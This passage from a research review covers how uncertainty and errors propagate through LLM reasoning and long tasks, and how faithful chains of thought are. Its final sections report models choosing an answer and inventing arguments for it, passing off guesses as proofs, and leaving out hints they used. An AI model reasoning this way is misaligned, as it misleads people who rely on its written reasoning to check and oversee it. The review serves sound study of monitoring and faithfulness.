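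Grünefeld and colleagues summarise their results as a "steeper and less linear" fall in uncertainty when the answer is right. The fall was steeper on nearly all the measures. It was less linear in the two reasoning models, but in Llama-3.1 uncertainty followed a straight line more closely in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. The epistemic measure for the final answer was lower in incorrect solutions than in correct ones, so a monitor that treated every low reading as reassuring would make mistakes.

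The paper also examines one intermediate decision Qwen3 made while solving two versions of a dice problem, which asked how much more likely one event was than another. Both times, the model considered answering with a difference or a ratio. In the version it got wrong, it chose the ratio, and at that point the uncertainty signal rose to about 2.4 times its average in the surrounding 200 tokens. But the signal had many other peaks, and the largest came at purely structural points, such as the heading of the final answer, so someone who did not already know where the mistake was could not have picked out the peak at that choice.

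Some peaks in entropy reflect a choice of words. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) reproduces one long solution by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, with ten points selected for high entropy. Six of them came after the outcome was settled, when all sampled continuations reached the right answer and the model was only choosing between interchangeable phrasings.

### Uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions

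These measures describe uncertainty at a token without showing whether it comes from the current step or an earlier one. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate the two for agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions. They call the two parts intrinsic and extrinsic uncertainty. If x is the task and y_1, y_2 and so on are the agent's decisions, then:

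H(y_t | x) = H(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1), x) + Σ I(y_t ; y_i | y_(i+1), …, y_(t−1), x)

H is entropy, so the first term is the uncertainty that remains once all earlier decisions are known. I is mutual information, which is how much knowing one decision reduces uncertainty about another. The sum runs over the earlier decisions.

Suppose a model is asked about a household's electricity bill. Half the time it blames the heater, and half the time it blames the supplier's prices. It recommends a timer 90% of the time after blaming the heater and 10% of the time after blaming the prices. Overall, it recommends a timer half the time, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it will do so. Knowing which cause the model blamed reduces this to 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits come from uncertainty about which cause it will blame.

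This is uncertainty about what the model will do, which can differ from how much doubt the evidence warrants. If the model blamed the heater every time, no uncertainty would carry over to the recommendation, even though the only evidence would still be that two events happened in the same month.

Calculating the inherited part exactly would require exploring an exponentially growing number of possible histories. UProp instead samples ten complete runs, with ten possible decisions at each step, and estimates what a decision inherits from the one before it as:

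inherited part ≈ −log Σ K(d)

Here d is the difference in wording between a sampled decision and the one the run followed, and K is a weight that shrinks as d grows. The estimate is larger when the sampled decisions are more varied.

This formula does not include the later decision. If the model recommended the timer 90% of the time regardless of its diagnosis, none of the recommendation's uncertainty would come from the diagnosis. But UProp's estimate would not change, because the sampled diagnoses would be just as varied. So UProp cannot detect the case from the first section in which a weak premise is harmless because the conclusion hardly depends on it.

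UProp still predicted failure somewhat better than methods that average the uncertainty of separate steps. Its mean AUROC over five models was 0.771 on operating-system tasks, compared with 0.748 for the best alternative. On StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it was 0.628 compared with 0.593. Leaving out the uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions lowered the AUROC on the operating-system tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 points. This inherited uncertainty made up most of the total after the first few steps, partly because the sum gains a term with every earlier decision.

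UProp showed little of this advantage in a later test. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it with Qwen3-8B and reported an AUROC of 0.56 on yes/no questions from BoolQ and 0.46 on StrategyQA. The paper's own method scored 0.80 and 0.69, but it had the benefit of training on labelled examples.

LProp is designed for handoffs, where one step or agent passes its result to the next. It passes on a list of candidate answers, each with a weight and some of the activations behind it, and revises the weights when new evidence arrives. A single uncertainty score would not identify the alternatives to the leading answer. In the simplest form of LProp, each new weight is proportional to the old weight times exp(ρ), where ρ is a learned adjustment for that candidate. If two answers have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and new evidence triples the second weight but leaves the first unchanged, the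 products are 0.6 and 1.2, which are rescaled to 0.33 and 0.67 so that they sum to 1.

### Keeping an early low value from disappearing

Averaging over a chain can hide one very uncertain step. Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, try to prevent this with a running figure:

p_i = δ × q_i + (1 − δ) × p_(i−1)

Here q_i is the confidence of step i, calculated from the probabilities of the tokens most closely connected to the previous step. The running value p starts at q_1, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the newest step.

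Suppose the first step has a confidence of 0.2 and the next four have 0.9. The plain average is 0.76. With δ = 0.2, the running figure goes from 0.2 to 0.34, 0.45, 0.54 and finally 0.61, so the early doubt counts for more than it does in the plain average. With δ = 0.5, the final figure is 0.86, so the early doubt counts for less. Mao and Venkat found that values of δ between 0.2 and 0.6 generally worked best, a range that includes both cases.

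In longer chains, early doubt counts for less in the final figure, whatever δ is. After n steps, the first step has a weight of (1 − δ)^(n − 1), compared with 1/n in a plain average. Even with δ = 0.2, this weight is below 1/n from the thirteenth step onwards, and after 21 steps it is about 1%.

The method improved calibration in most tests. On a set of Chinese university entrance exam problems, the average gap between Qwen3-8B's confidence and its accuracy was 3.6 points, compared with 10.1 for the best alternative. But for Gemma3-12B on causal reasoning questions, one alternative was slightly better, at 10.1 points against 11.0. The paper doesn't report AUROC, so we can't tell from these results how well the method separates right answers from wrong ones.

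The running figure also does not depend on the content of the steps. In the five-step example, it is 0.61 whether or not the final answer relies on the doubtful first step. If the figures were conditional probabilities that each step is right, confidence in the whole chain would be 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.13. If the final answer did not rely on the first step, its proper confidence might be 0.9.

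### Predicting the answer without tracking support

Researchers judge nearly all these methods by whether they predict the final answer or its correctness. Such predictions are useful for deciding when to stop reasoning or start again, but a method can make them without representing the support for any particular intermediate claim.

The outcome distribution can move sharply towards one answer even when the reasoning behind that answer is unsupported. In the book problem, this happened when Llama wrote "loss" and adopted a false premise. Someone who took the shift as evidence of support would have become more confident because of the model's mistake.

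Models also generally become more committed to their answers as they reason, even when their solutions are wrong. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning of five models at every tenth of its length and made them answer immediately. The probability the models gave their eventual answer generally rose as they saw more of their own reasoning, and their confidence grew at similar rates for right and wrong answers. A similar rise occurs in models that also process images. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) attributes it to the models' commitment to their own reasoning, which makes the coming answer more predictable but not better supported.

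Probes trained on correctness avoid this problem. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether the "intermediate answers" that reasoning models reach before their final one are correct. The AUROC was above 0.7 on the kind of problem used for training, and above 0.9 for one model on competition mathematics. But these intermediate answers are candidate answers to the whole problem, each reached by one line of reasoning, rather than premises like "the heater caused the rise". The probes also transferred unevenly to other kinds of problem. One trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.56 on logic questions.

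A correctness probe may also be detecting how hard a question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to predictions of correctness across questions after controlling for difficulty. They could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question, so difficulty doesn't account for all of the signal.

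Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of whether such signals can find a faulty step, in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They took failed solutions by two Qwen3 reasoning models (4 and 8 billion parameters) and had the model generate new continuations from points throughout each solution, to find the step after which it hardly ever recovered. A probe trained on final correctness had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as sentence length and signs of backtracking, reached 0.77 to 0.78.

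In some of the larger model's failed solutions, one step had ruled out recovery. The probe still gave 81% of these solutions at least a 0.5 probability of being correct. The researchers also trained a probe to find the decisive step in the smaller model's solutions. In ten runs, this probe never beat a rule that always guessed a late step, using only the solution's length.

This does not prove the information is absent. The researchers located each decisive step from only 4 to 16 continuations per point, so some of their labels are probably wrong. An average of several probes beat the length rule in one of two versions. For the larger model, the correctness probe's output was also lower at the decisive step than at similar positions in the same solution. But the decisive step is where the model makes an error it does not recover from, which may not be where it draws its least supported conclusion,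 since a model can recover from a bad guess yet fail to recover from a reasonable inference that happens to be false.

*PropUQ-MAS* (2026) comes closer to testing uncertainty about individual claims. It tests how well estimates of inherited uncertainty predict errors in the intermediate outputs of a team of medical agents, and reports consistent improvements over other methods. However, GPT-5.5 labeled the outputs for serious errors rather than for weak support.

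To test whether a signal tracks the support for a claim or the probability of the final outcome, an experiment would have to vary the two independently. In the household problem, researchers could write some versions in which the evidence gives the heater claim a probability of 0.6 and others in which it gives 0.2, keeping the sentence that states the claim identical. They could then add the supplier's price cut to half of each set. By the earlier calculation, the weaker evidence lowers the probability of a smaller bill by 24 percentage points without the price cut but by only 2 with it. A signal that tracks support for the heater claim should therefore drop by the same amount with or without the price cut, while one that tracks the outcome should hardly change when the price cut is present.

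The researchers would need many such problems, including some where a poorly supported claim happens to be true, and would need to test the probe on problems not used to train it. The versions would also have to match in length and difficulty. A probe trained on another model reading the same text, like the one Zur and colleagues trained on Gemma, would show how much of the signal any reader could recover from the text.

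Finding such a signal wouldn't show that the model uses it. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a model can use its doubt only by putting it into words, because it chooses each token on the basis of the text so far. Adding a short expression of doubt to failed solutions turned around 15% of them into correct ones. Like Theron's planted ratings, this shows only that written doubt has an effect. Unwritten doubt could have one too, because a model also draws on its activations at earlier tokens when it writes later ones.

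Steering could settle this. Researchers could lower the internal signal for the heater claim from the level that goes with 0.6 to the level that goes with 0.2, leaving the text unchanged. A model that used the signal correctly would then lower its confidence in a smaller bill much more when there is no price cut than when there is one. If confidence fell equally in both cases, the signal would be acting as general doubt, much like Theron's planted 10%.

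## A running-sum experiment on how errors grow in long tasks

If models seldom notice their own mistakes, as Theron found, the mistakes should pile up as a task gets longer. A simple argument says how fast. If a model has a chance e of making an error at each step, and any error ruins the result, its chance of completing n steps is:

P(success) = (1 − e)^n

If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance of making no errors is 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes this argument about compounding errors to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others. In 2023 LeCun called models that write one token after another "doomed".

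Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same formula for the number of steps a model completes half the time, which is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e). This gives 69 steps at a per-step error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes tasks ten times as long feasible, even though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps.

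Both readings make two assumptions that don't hold up well. The first is that errors are independent, so the chance of an error stays at e regardless of how long the run has lasted or what has already gone wrong. The second is that the model never repairs an error.

### The running-sum task

Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and answered with the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the right answers after each word in that order are 88, 57 and −7.

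Long tasks usually mix planning, knowledge and execution. In this experiment, the words supply the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so only execution can fail. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy fell slowly. So most of the difficulty came from combining the lookups with updating the total.

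The researchers used two scores. Turn accuracy counts a turn as right if the new total follows from the model's previous total, even if the previous total was wrong. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake up to a given turn.

Seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answered without any written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that many failed runs by turn 15, which doesn't fit a nearly perfect first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge.

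### Errors that make further errors likelier

Turn accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer or because it contains more mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, any remaining drop had to come from length.

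Both causes lowered accuracy. At turn 100, accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The researchers call the second effect self-conditioning.

Larger models lost less accuracy as the task got longer, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Three models with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but became less accurate as errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to write the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more mistakes. Learning a task from a few examples in the prompt depends on the same tendency to continue a pattern, and larger models are better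 at such learning.

Self-conditioning makes further mistakes more likely after the first, which does the most harm in tasks where the model could otherwise have recovered. It does not lower the chance of a flawless run, because such a run contains no mistakes to condition on. Only the effect of length can make that chance fall faster than (1 − e)^n.

The researchers also read descriptions of failed runs by agents on more realistic tasks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. This evidence is weaker, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because the same part of the task stays hard.

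### Thinking before each turn

Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the answer right, not for continuing the text in the most likely way. The second is that the researchers had removed the reasoning of earlier turns from the conversation, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

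A model that ignores its earlier totals has to recompute the sum from the words in the conversation. If the Qwen3 models did this, thinking protected them because they stopped relying on intermediate conclusions. Recomputing is practical for a short sum but not for a conclusion that took days of work.

Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not remove the effect in Gemma3. However, the Gemma3 models' earlier reasoning had to stay in the context, because they stopped reasoning without it. So the comparison can't show whether the training or the deletion of earlier reasoning made the difference.

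Telling Gemma3 to check its previous total before each turn helped at first, but the model then collapsed sooner because the extra text filled its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The same instruction barely helped the Qwen3 models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

A Gemma3 model did better when shown only its most recent turns, and it kept going longer with shorter windows. A short window reduces the length of the context as well as removing earlier errors, so this test doesn't show which change mattered. The test also relies on the last total containing everything the model needs, which is a peculiarity of this task.

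Removing earlier reasoning from the context also makes errors in it harder to notice. *LEAD* (2026) found that splitting a long puzzle into isolated steps made models more reliable than just shortening the context did. Its method restores a little context by looking a few steps ahead and combining overlapping predictions, so that the model can still correct errors. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) instead replaces each stretch of reasoning with a summary. The model continues from that summary, which is its only record of its earlier conclusions and the reasons for them.

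Thinking does not protect models from every kind of earlier error. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (*Contextual Drag*, 2026) showed 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check those solutions before writing their own. The table gives the share of correct answers on hard questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. There were only 10 questions from 2024 and 13 from 2025, with 16 attempts at each question.

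| Model | 2024, no draft | 2024, one wrong draft | 2025, no draft | 2025, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 51.9% | 18.8% |

Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the models' new solutions also resembled the wrong draft more closely than solutions written from scratch did. Thinking may have helped less here because a wrong solution to the same problem gives the model an approach to follow, which makes it harder to ignore than a wrong total from an earlier turn.

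### A wrong value that the model keeps using

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separated types of error that a single score would combine. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it wrote how many it had seen so far, copied a code and added two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to say so instead. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines.

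The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either machine. Errors in processing the current record stayed between 0.4% and 0.5% per step on the first machine, with no clear rise. Errors in recognizing repeated codes rose from 0.2% to 1.1% per step after step 200, partly because the longest gaps between repeats could only occur late. A single per-step error rate e therefore doesn't describe the model even within one run, since the rate depends on the operation and can change over time.

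Serval sees no conflict with the running-sum results, because the counter only requires adding 1, while the running sum requires a lookup and a two-digit addition. The counter was also fragile, failing in all 20 runs on both machines when a block of irrelevant text came before each record. The irrelevant text had no clear effect on the processing of the current record.

In a further test, Serval changed the counter in one of the model's own answers, around step 100, to 10 more than the true value. The count in the conversation visibly jumped by 11, but in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number.

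The running-sum experiment's turn accuracy would count all of those later steps as correct. The model carried an error forward without self-conditioning. It treated the latest number as settled, although the jump was good evidence against it. However, the task in effect asked it to carry the previous number forward, and a model that thinks first might behave differently.

When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every message, all 20 runs returned to that count within two steps. A single reminder, which Serval tested only with the irrelevant text present, was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never recovered and four recovered but later went wrong again.

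### When an error grows and when it shrinks

In Serval's counter, an error of 10 stays an error of 10, but in other tasks an early error can grow or shrink by the final result. In *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe this using each step's sensitivity to earlier steps, which is the most that a small change in an earlier step's output can change the later step's output.

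Suppose step 2 has a sensitivity of 0.5 to step 1, and step 3 has a sensitivity of 0.5 to step 2 and 0.3 to step 1. An error in step 1 can reach step 3 directly or through step 2, so its total effect is at most 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55 times its size. The general rule is:

ρ(i, t) = J(i, t) + Σ J(k, t) × ρ(i, k)

J is the direct sensitivity, ρ is the total effect of step i on step t, and the sum runs over the steps k between them. Adding up the effects of all earlier steps on the last one gives the error amplification factor. If each step depends only on the one before it, after ten steps an error grows to about six times its original size with a sensitivity of 1.2 and shrinks to about a tenth with a sensitivity of 0.8.

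Errors shrink in the household example too, because each conclusion there moves by only 0.6 of any change in the one before it.

Li and colleagues proved that small networks trained to imitate gradient descent, a method that approaches an answer in repeated steps, end up with sensitivities below one. These networks are more accurate with longer chains, the opposite of what (1 − e)^n predicts.

The researchers also fine-tuned small language models on graph problems of one to six steps. The extra loss from building on the model's own steps instead of correct ones grew quickly, as did the upper limit they calculated from the sensitivities. But the limit was about 8 times the actual figure for a Qwen model and between 100,000 and a million times for a Llama and a Gemma model, so it can show that errors are growing but not how large they will be. The theory also works best for small deviations,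 so it is less suited to larger ones such as writing "loss" instead of "profit".

Training can change these sensitivities. A method that shortens the chains and simulates low-precision arithmetic during training reduced the amplification factor to between a third and an eighth. Average accuracy rose by 3.5% over earlier methods, and by 8.2% on longer inputs.

### Errors concentrated in a few tokens

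Arbuzov and colleagues reject the idea that every token carries the same risk. Most tokens follow from grammar and nearby text, and become easier to predict as the context grows. A few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, depend on distant context and decide whether the answer is right. With k key tokens among n, the formula becomes:

P(success) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

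Here e_key is the error rate for key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate for all other tokens. If e_key is 1%, e_non is practically zero, and the number of key tokens, k, grows with the square root of the total, n, then a text of 100 tokens has 10 key tokens and a 90% chance of being right. A text of 10,000 tokens has 100 key tokens and a 37% chance. If k stops growing as the text gets longer, the risk of an error stops growing too.

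How quickly success decays depends on how k, the number of key tokens, grows with the output length n, and there is little evidence on that. The main measurement Arbuzov and colleagues cite is that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. If that share stays fixed, k grows in proportion to n and success still decays exponentially, only more slowly. With a 1% error rate on the key tokens, the success rate would be 40% after 1,000 tokens and 0.01% after 10,000. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates together on one set of tasks. Every answer matters in the running sum, so having errors concentrated in a few key tokens would not help there.

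### What recovery changes

The assumption that models never repair an error matters even more. Suppose a model that is on track has a 2% chance of going wrong at each step, and a model that has gone wrong has a 10% chance of getting back on track. If x is the share of runs on track, the share one step later is:

0.98 × x + 0.10 × (1 − x)

The share of correct runs stops falling when as many runs recover as go wrong, which happens at 0.10 / (0.02 + 0.10), or 83%. The table compares this with the results for a lower recovery rate and for no recovery.

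| Steps | On track, no recovery | On track, 1% recovery per step | On track, 10% recovery per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 82% | 88% |
| 50 | 36% | 48% | 83% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 83% |

All three columns have the same error rate, so a single-step score would not distinguish them. Self-conditioning could move a model from the last column towards the middle one by making it harder for the model to recover from errors.

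Recovery does not make error-free runs more common. In every column, only 13% of runs are error-free after 100 steps. Errors are harmless in a proof, where the model can cross out a bad line, but not when an agent has already deleted a file or sent a payment.

Actual recovery rates vary widely. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut off the last quarter of chains of thought from five reasoning models and had the models write it again. Depending on the model and the set of questions, the models repeated their original answer 14% to 62% of the time when it was wrong and 45% to 96% of the time when it was right. Many chains that end in a wrong answer can therefore still reach a different one, but the new answer may also be wrong, and some chains that had reached the right answer lost it.

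Models recover from an error more easily when something alerts them to it. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which placed agents in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after much trial and error. They did worse at remembering details over hundreds of actions when no error message prompted them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, discusses the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are particularly bad at correcting without outside help. If so, models could recover from a smaller share of their errors as they make fewer of them.

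### The weight of the first step

An early error leaves the model more time to recover, but more of the later reasoning may depend on it. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on competition mathematics with two small reasoning models. The researchers defined the first step as everything before the model first wrote "Alternatively", and made the model answer from that step alone. When this early answer was wrong, accuracy after the full chain was 40% lower on average.

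Question difficulty may explain part of that gap, since both answers are more likely to be wrong on a hard question. The gap remained when the researchers grouped the questions by difficulty, but some questions within a group are still harder than others.

In a more controlled follow-up test, they took the text of a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and used the rest as the first step. In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% in a DeepSeek model and from 71.4% to 37.0% in Qwen3-8B. But this "first step" is a nearly finished solution, so the test mainly shows how much the models rely on such a solution.

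Naturally occurring mistakes did less damage. Liao and colleagues collected 53 questions, each with a wrong first step that two DeepSeek models had failed to recover from. Starting from these steps lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 11.4 points, or roughly two to six questions, for most of the eight models tested. The largest, Qwen3-235B, was unaffected. None of these tests put the same mistake into a later step, so they show that early errors do harm but not that they do more harm than late ones.

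### Long tasks in late 2026

In 2025, Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tested could handle no more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The simple formula gives an error rate of about one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and about one in 1,900 for Claude-4 Sonnet.

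Current models do much longer and more varied work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes half the time. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of feasible tasks doubles every 3.6 months.

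If each minute of a 40-hour task counted as one step, a model with a 50% success rate would make an unrepaired error about once every 3,500 minutes. A model with a 1% chance of such an error per minute would have a time horizon of only 69 minutes. The time horizon doesn't show whether current models make very few errors or repair most of them.

Task length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but it rose steadily outside that range. A constant risk of failure per minute would have made the 30-minute tasks clearly harder than the 2-minute ones.

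Models remain weaker where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Programmers can spot a mistake when a test fails, but a poor idea for an evaluation produces no error message, so an early misjudgment may persist to the end. The weakness may instead come from training, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply where software cannot check success.

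## Tests of whether written reasoning shows what a conclusion rests on

An early misjudgment that produces no error message may still be visible in the chain of thought. A reader of the household's chain can see that it bases the timer recommendation on the heater claim, which it bases on two events in the same month. But this helps only if the recommendation really came from those steps. If the model would recommend a timer to everyone who mentions an electric heater, whatever else it writes, then the written argument has no effect on the recommendation, and finding a flaw in the argument wouldn't show where the recommendation came from.

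Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning shows what produced the answer. Researchers cannot determine this by reading the reasoning alone, so they change the question or the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

### Opposite questions with the same answer

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". The questions compared things like film release dates and the locations of places. A model contradicts itself if it gives the same answer to both questions in a pair. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step.

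One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. One response reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. The same reasoning shows that the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked whether it is, the model incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. This time it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Someone who saw only one of these responses would have no reason to suspect that the model was favoring "no" and choosing an argument to support it.

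The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model generally leaned towards yes or no on that type of question, and the lean favored the wrong answer on the question it did worse on. By this standard, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering, which could account for the lowest rates but not for GPT-4o-mini's.

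Another possible explanation is that the order of the names affects which facts a model recalls. Models often cited different dates for the same film in the two versions. But in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, they kept the same facts and switched the argument, which differences in recall cannot explain. That figure is uncertain because the software's labels for these switches agreed poorly with human labels.

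Raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens slightly increased its rate of unfaithful pairs. With the smaller budget, the model declined to answer at least once on 27% of the questions because it lacked information. With the larger budget, it did so on only 6.5%, and on some questions it instead invented reasons for a yes or a no, which a reader could mistake for real premises.

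*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports more cases of unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, from Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on. Some of the chains left out important parts of the model's decision without giving a false reason.

### Guesses written up as proofs

In the paired questions, the problem appears only when someone compares two chains. Arcuschin and colleagues also studied a fault visible in a single chain, which they call an unfaithful illogical shortcut. The model makes an obviously invalid inference, relies on it for the answer and never acknowledges the gap.

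One problem in the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, was to find all positive integers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking found that n = 1 works, since 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 4 × 3. For n = 2 it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which gives 14 on the left, so c² would have to be 3.5. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there are no solutions for any n ≥ 2.

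This is true, and n = 1 is the right answer. But one failed attempt rules out only the numbers in that attempt, while the claim covers every n from 2 upwards and every choice of a, b and c. The claim has almost no support on the page, but the words "careful examination" suggest it has a lot. If a longer task had used this result as a premise, nothing in the sentence would have marked it as a guess for the later steps.

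To measure how common this is, the researchers gave six models 215 Putnam problems whose answers are hard to guess. They kept only solutions with the right answer, because a wrong answer may come from an honest mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking then checked every step using eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the inference was obviously invalid and whether the model later admitted it. One researcher reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.

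| Model | Thinking | Right answers | Of these, with a confirmed shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 69 | 13 (18.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 114 | 5 (4.4%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 81 | 3 (3.7%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 172 | 2 (1.2%) |
| Qwen 72B | No | 41 | 10 (24.4%) |
| QwQ 32B | Yes | 115 | 1 (0.9%) |

The percentages for the last two models differ from the published 8.7% for Qwen 72B and 2.4% for QwQ, apparently because the paper divided each model's number of shortcuts by the other model's number of right answers. The correction widens the gap between models with and without thinking.

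Arcuschin and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound, partly because they counted only solutions with right answers. When Claude without thinking enabled made two more attempts at each of the 13 problems where it had used shortcuts, 17 of the 26 new solutions contained a shortcut. Only 5 of those 17 reached the right answer, compared with 8 of the 9 solutions without one. The other 12 solutions with shortcuts would have been left out of the table.

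The models may have had better grounds than they wrote down, such as a memory of the published answer. But the 2024 exam came out after these models' training data ended, and the researchers still confirmed 14 of the 17 shortcuts flagged in Claude's solutions to it.

In a separate chat, Claude without thinking flagged 17 of its own 21 shortcut steps as clearly illogical, but only 88 of its other 1,240 steps. This suggests that Claude could judge the support for a step but did not do so while writing. However, the prompt made the check easier by describing the kind of flaw to look for and including the correct answer. Theron suggested the same kind of check for the small models.

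Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for exposing unreliable answers than for confirming reliable ones. A visible gap is good evidence that the written steps support a claim poorly, but even a chain without gaps may have had little influence on the answer.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In April 2025, Anthropic published an experiment that tested whether models mention the hints they use when they write out their reasoning. Researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. Some hints pointed to wrong answers. When the models used a hint, Claude's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

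When a model uses a hint without mentioning it, readers cannot tell where its claim came from. Suppose the household had added that a neighbor blames the heater. If the model adopted the neighbor's opinion but wrote only about November, a reader would think the model had inferred the diagnosis itself and would check the wrong evidence.

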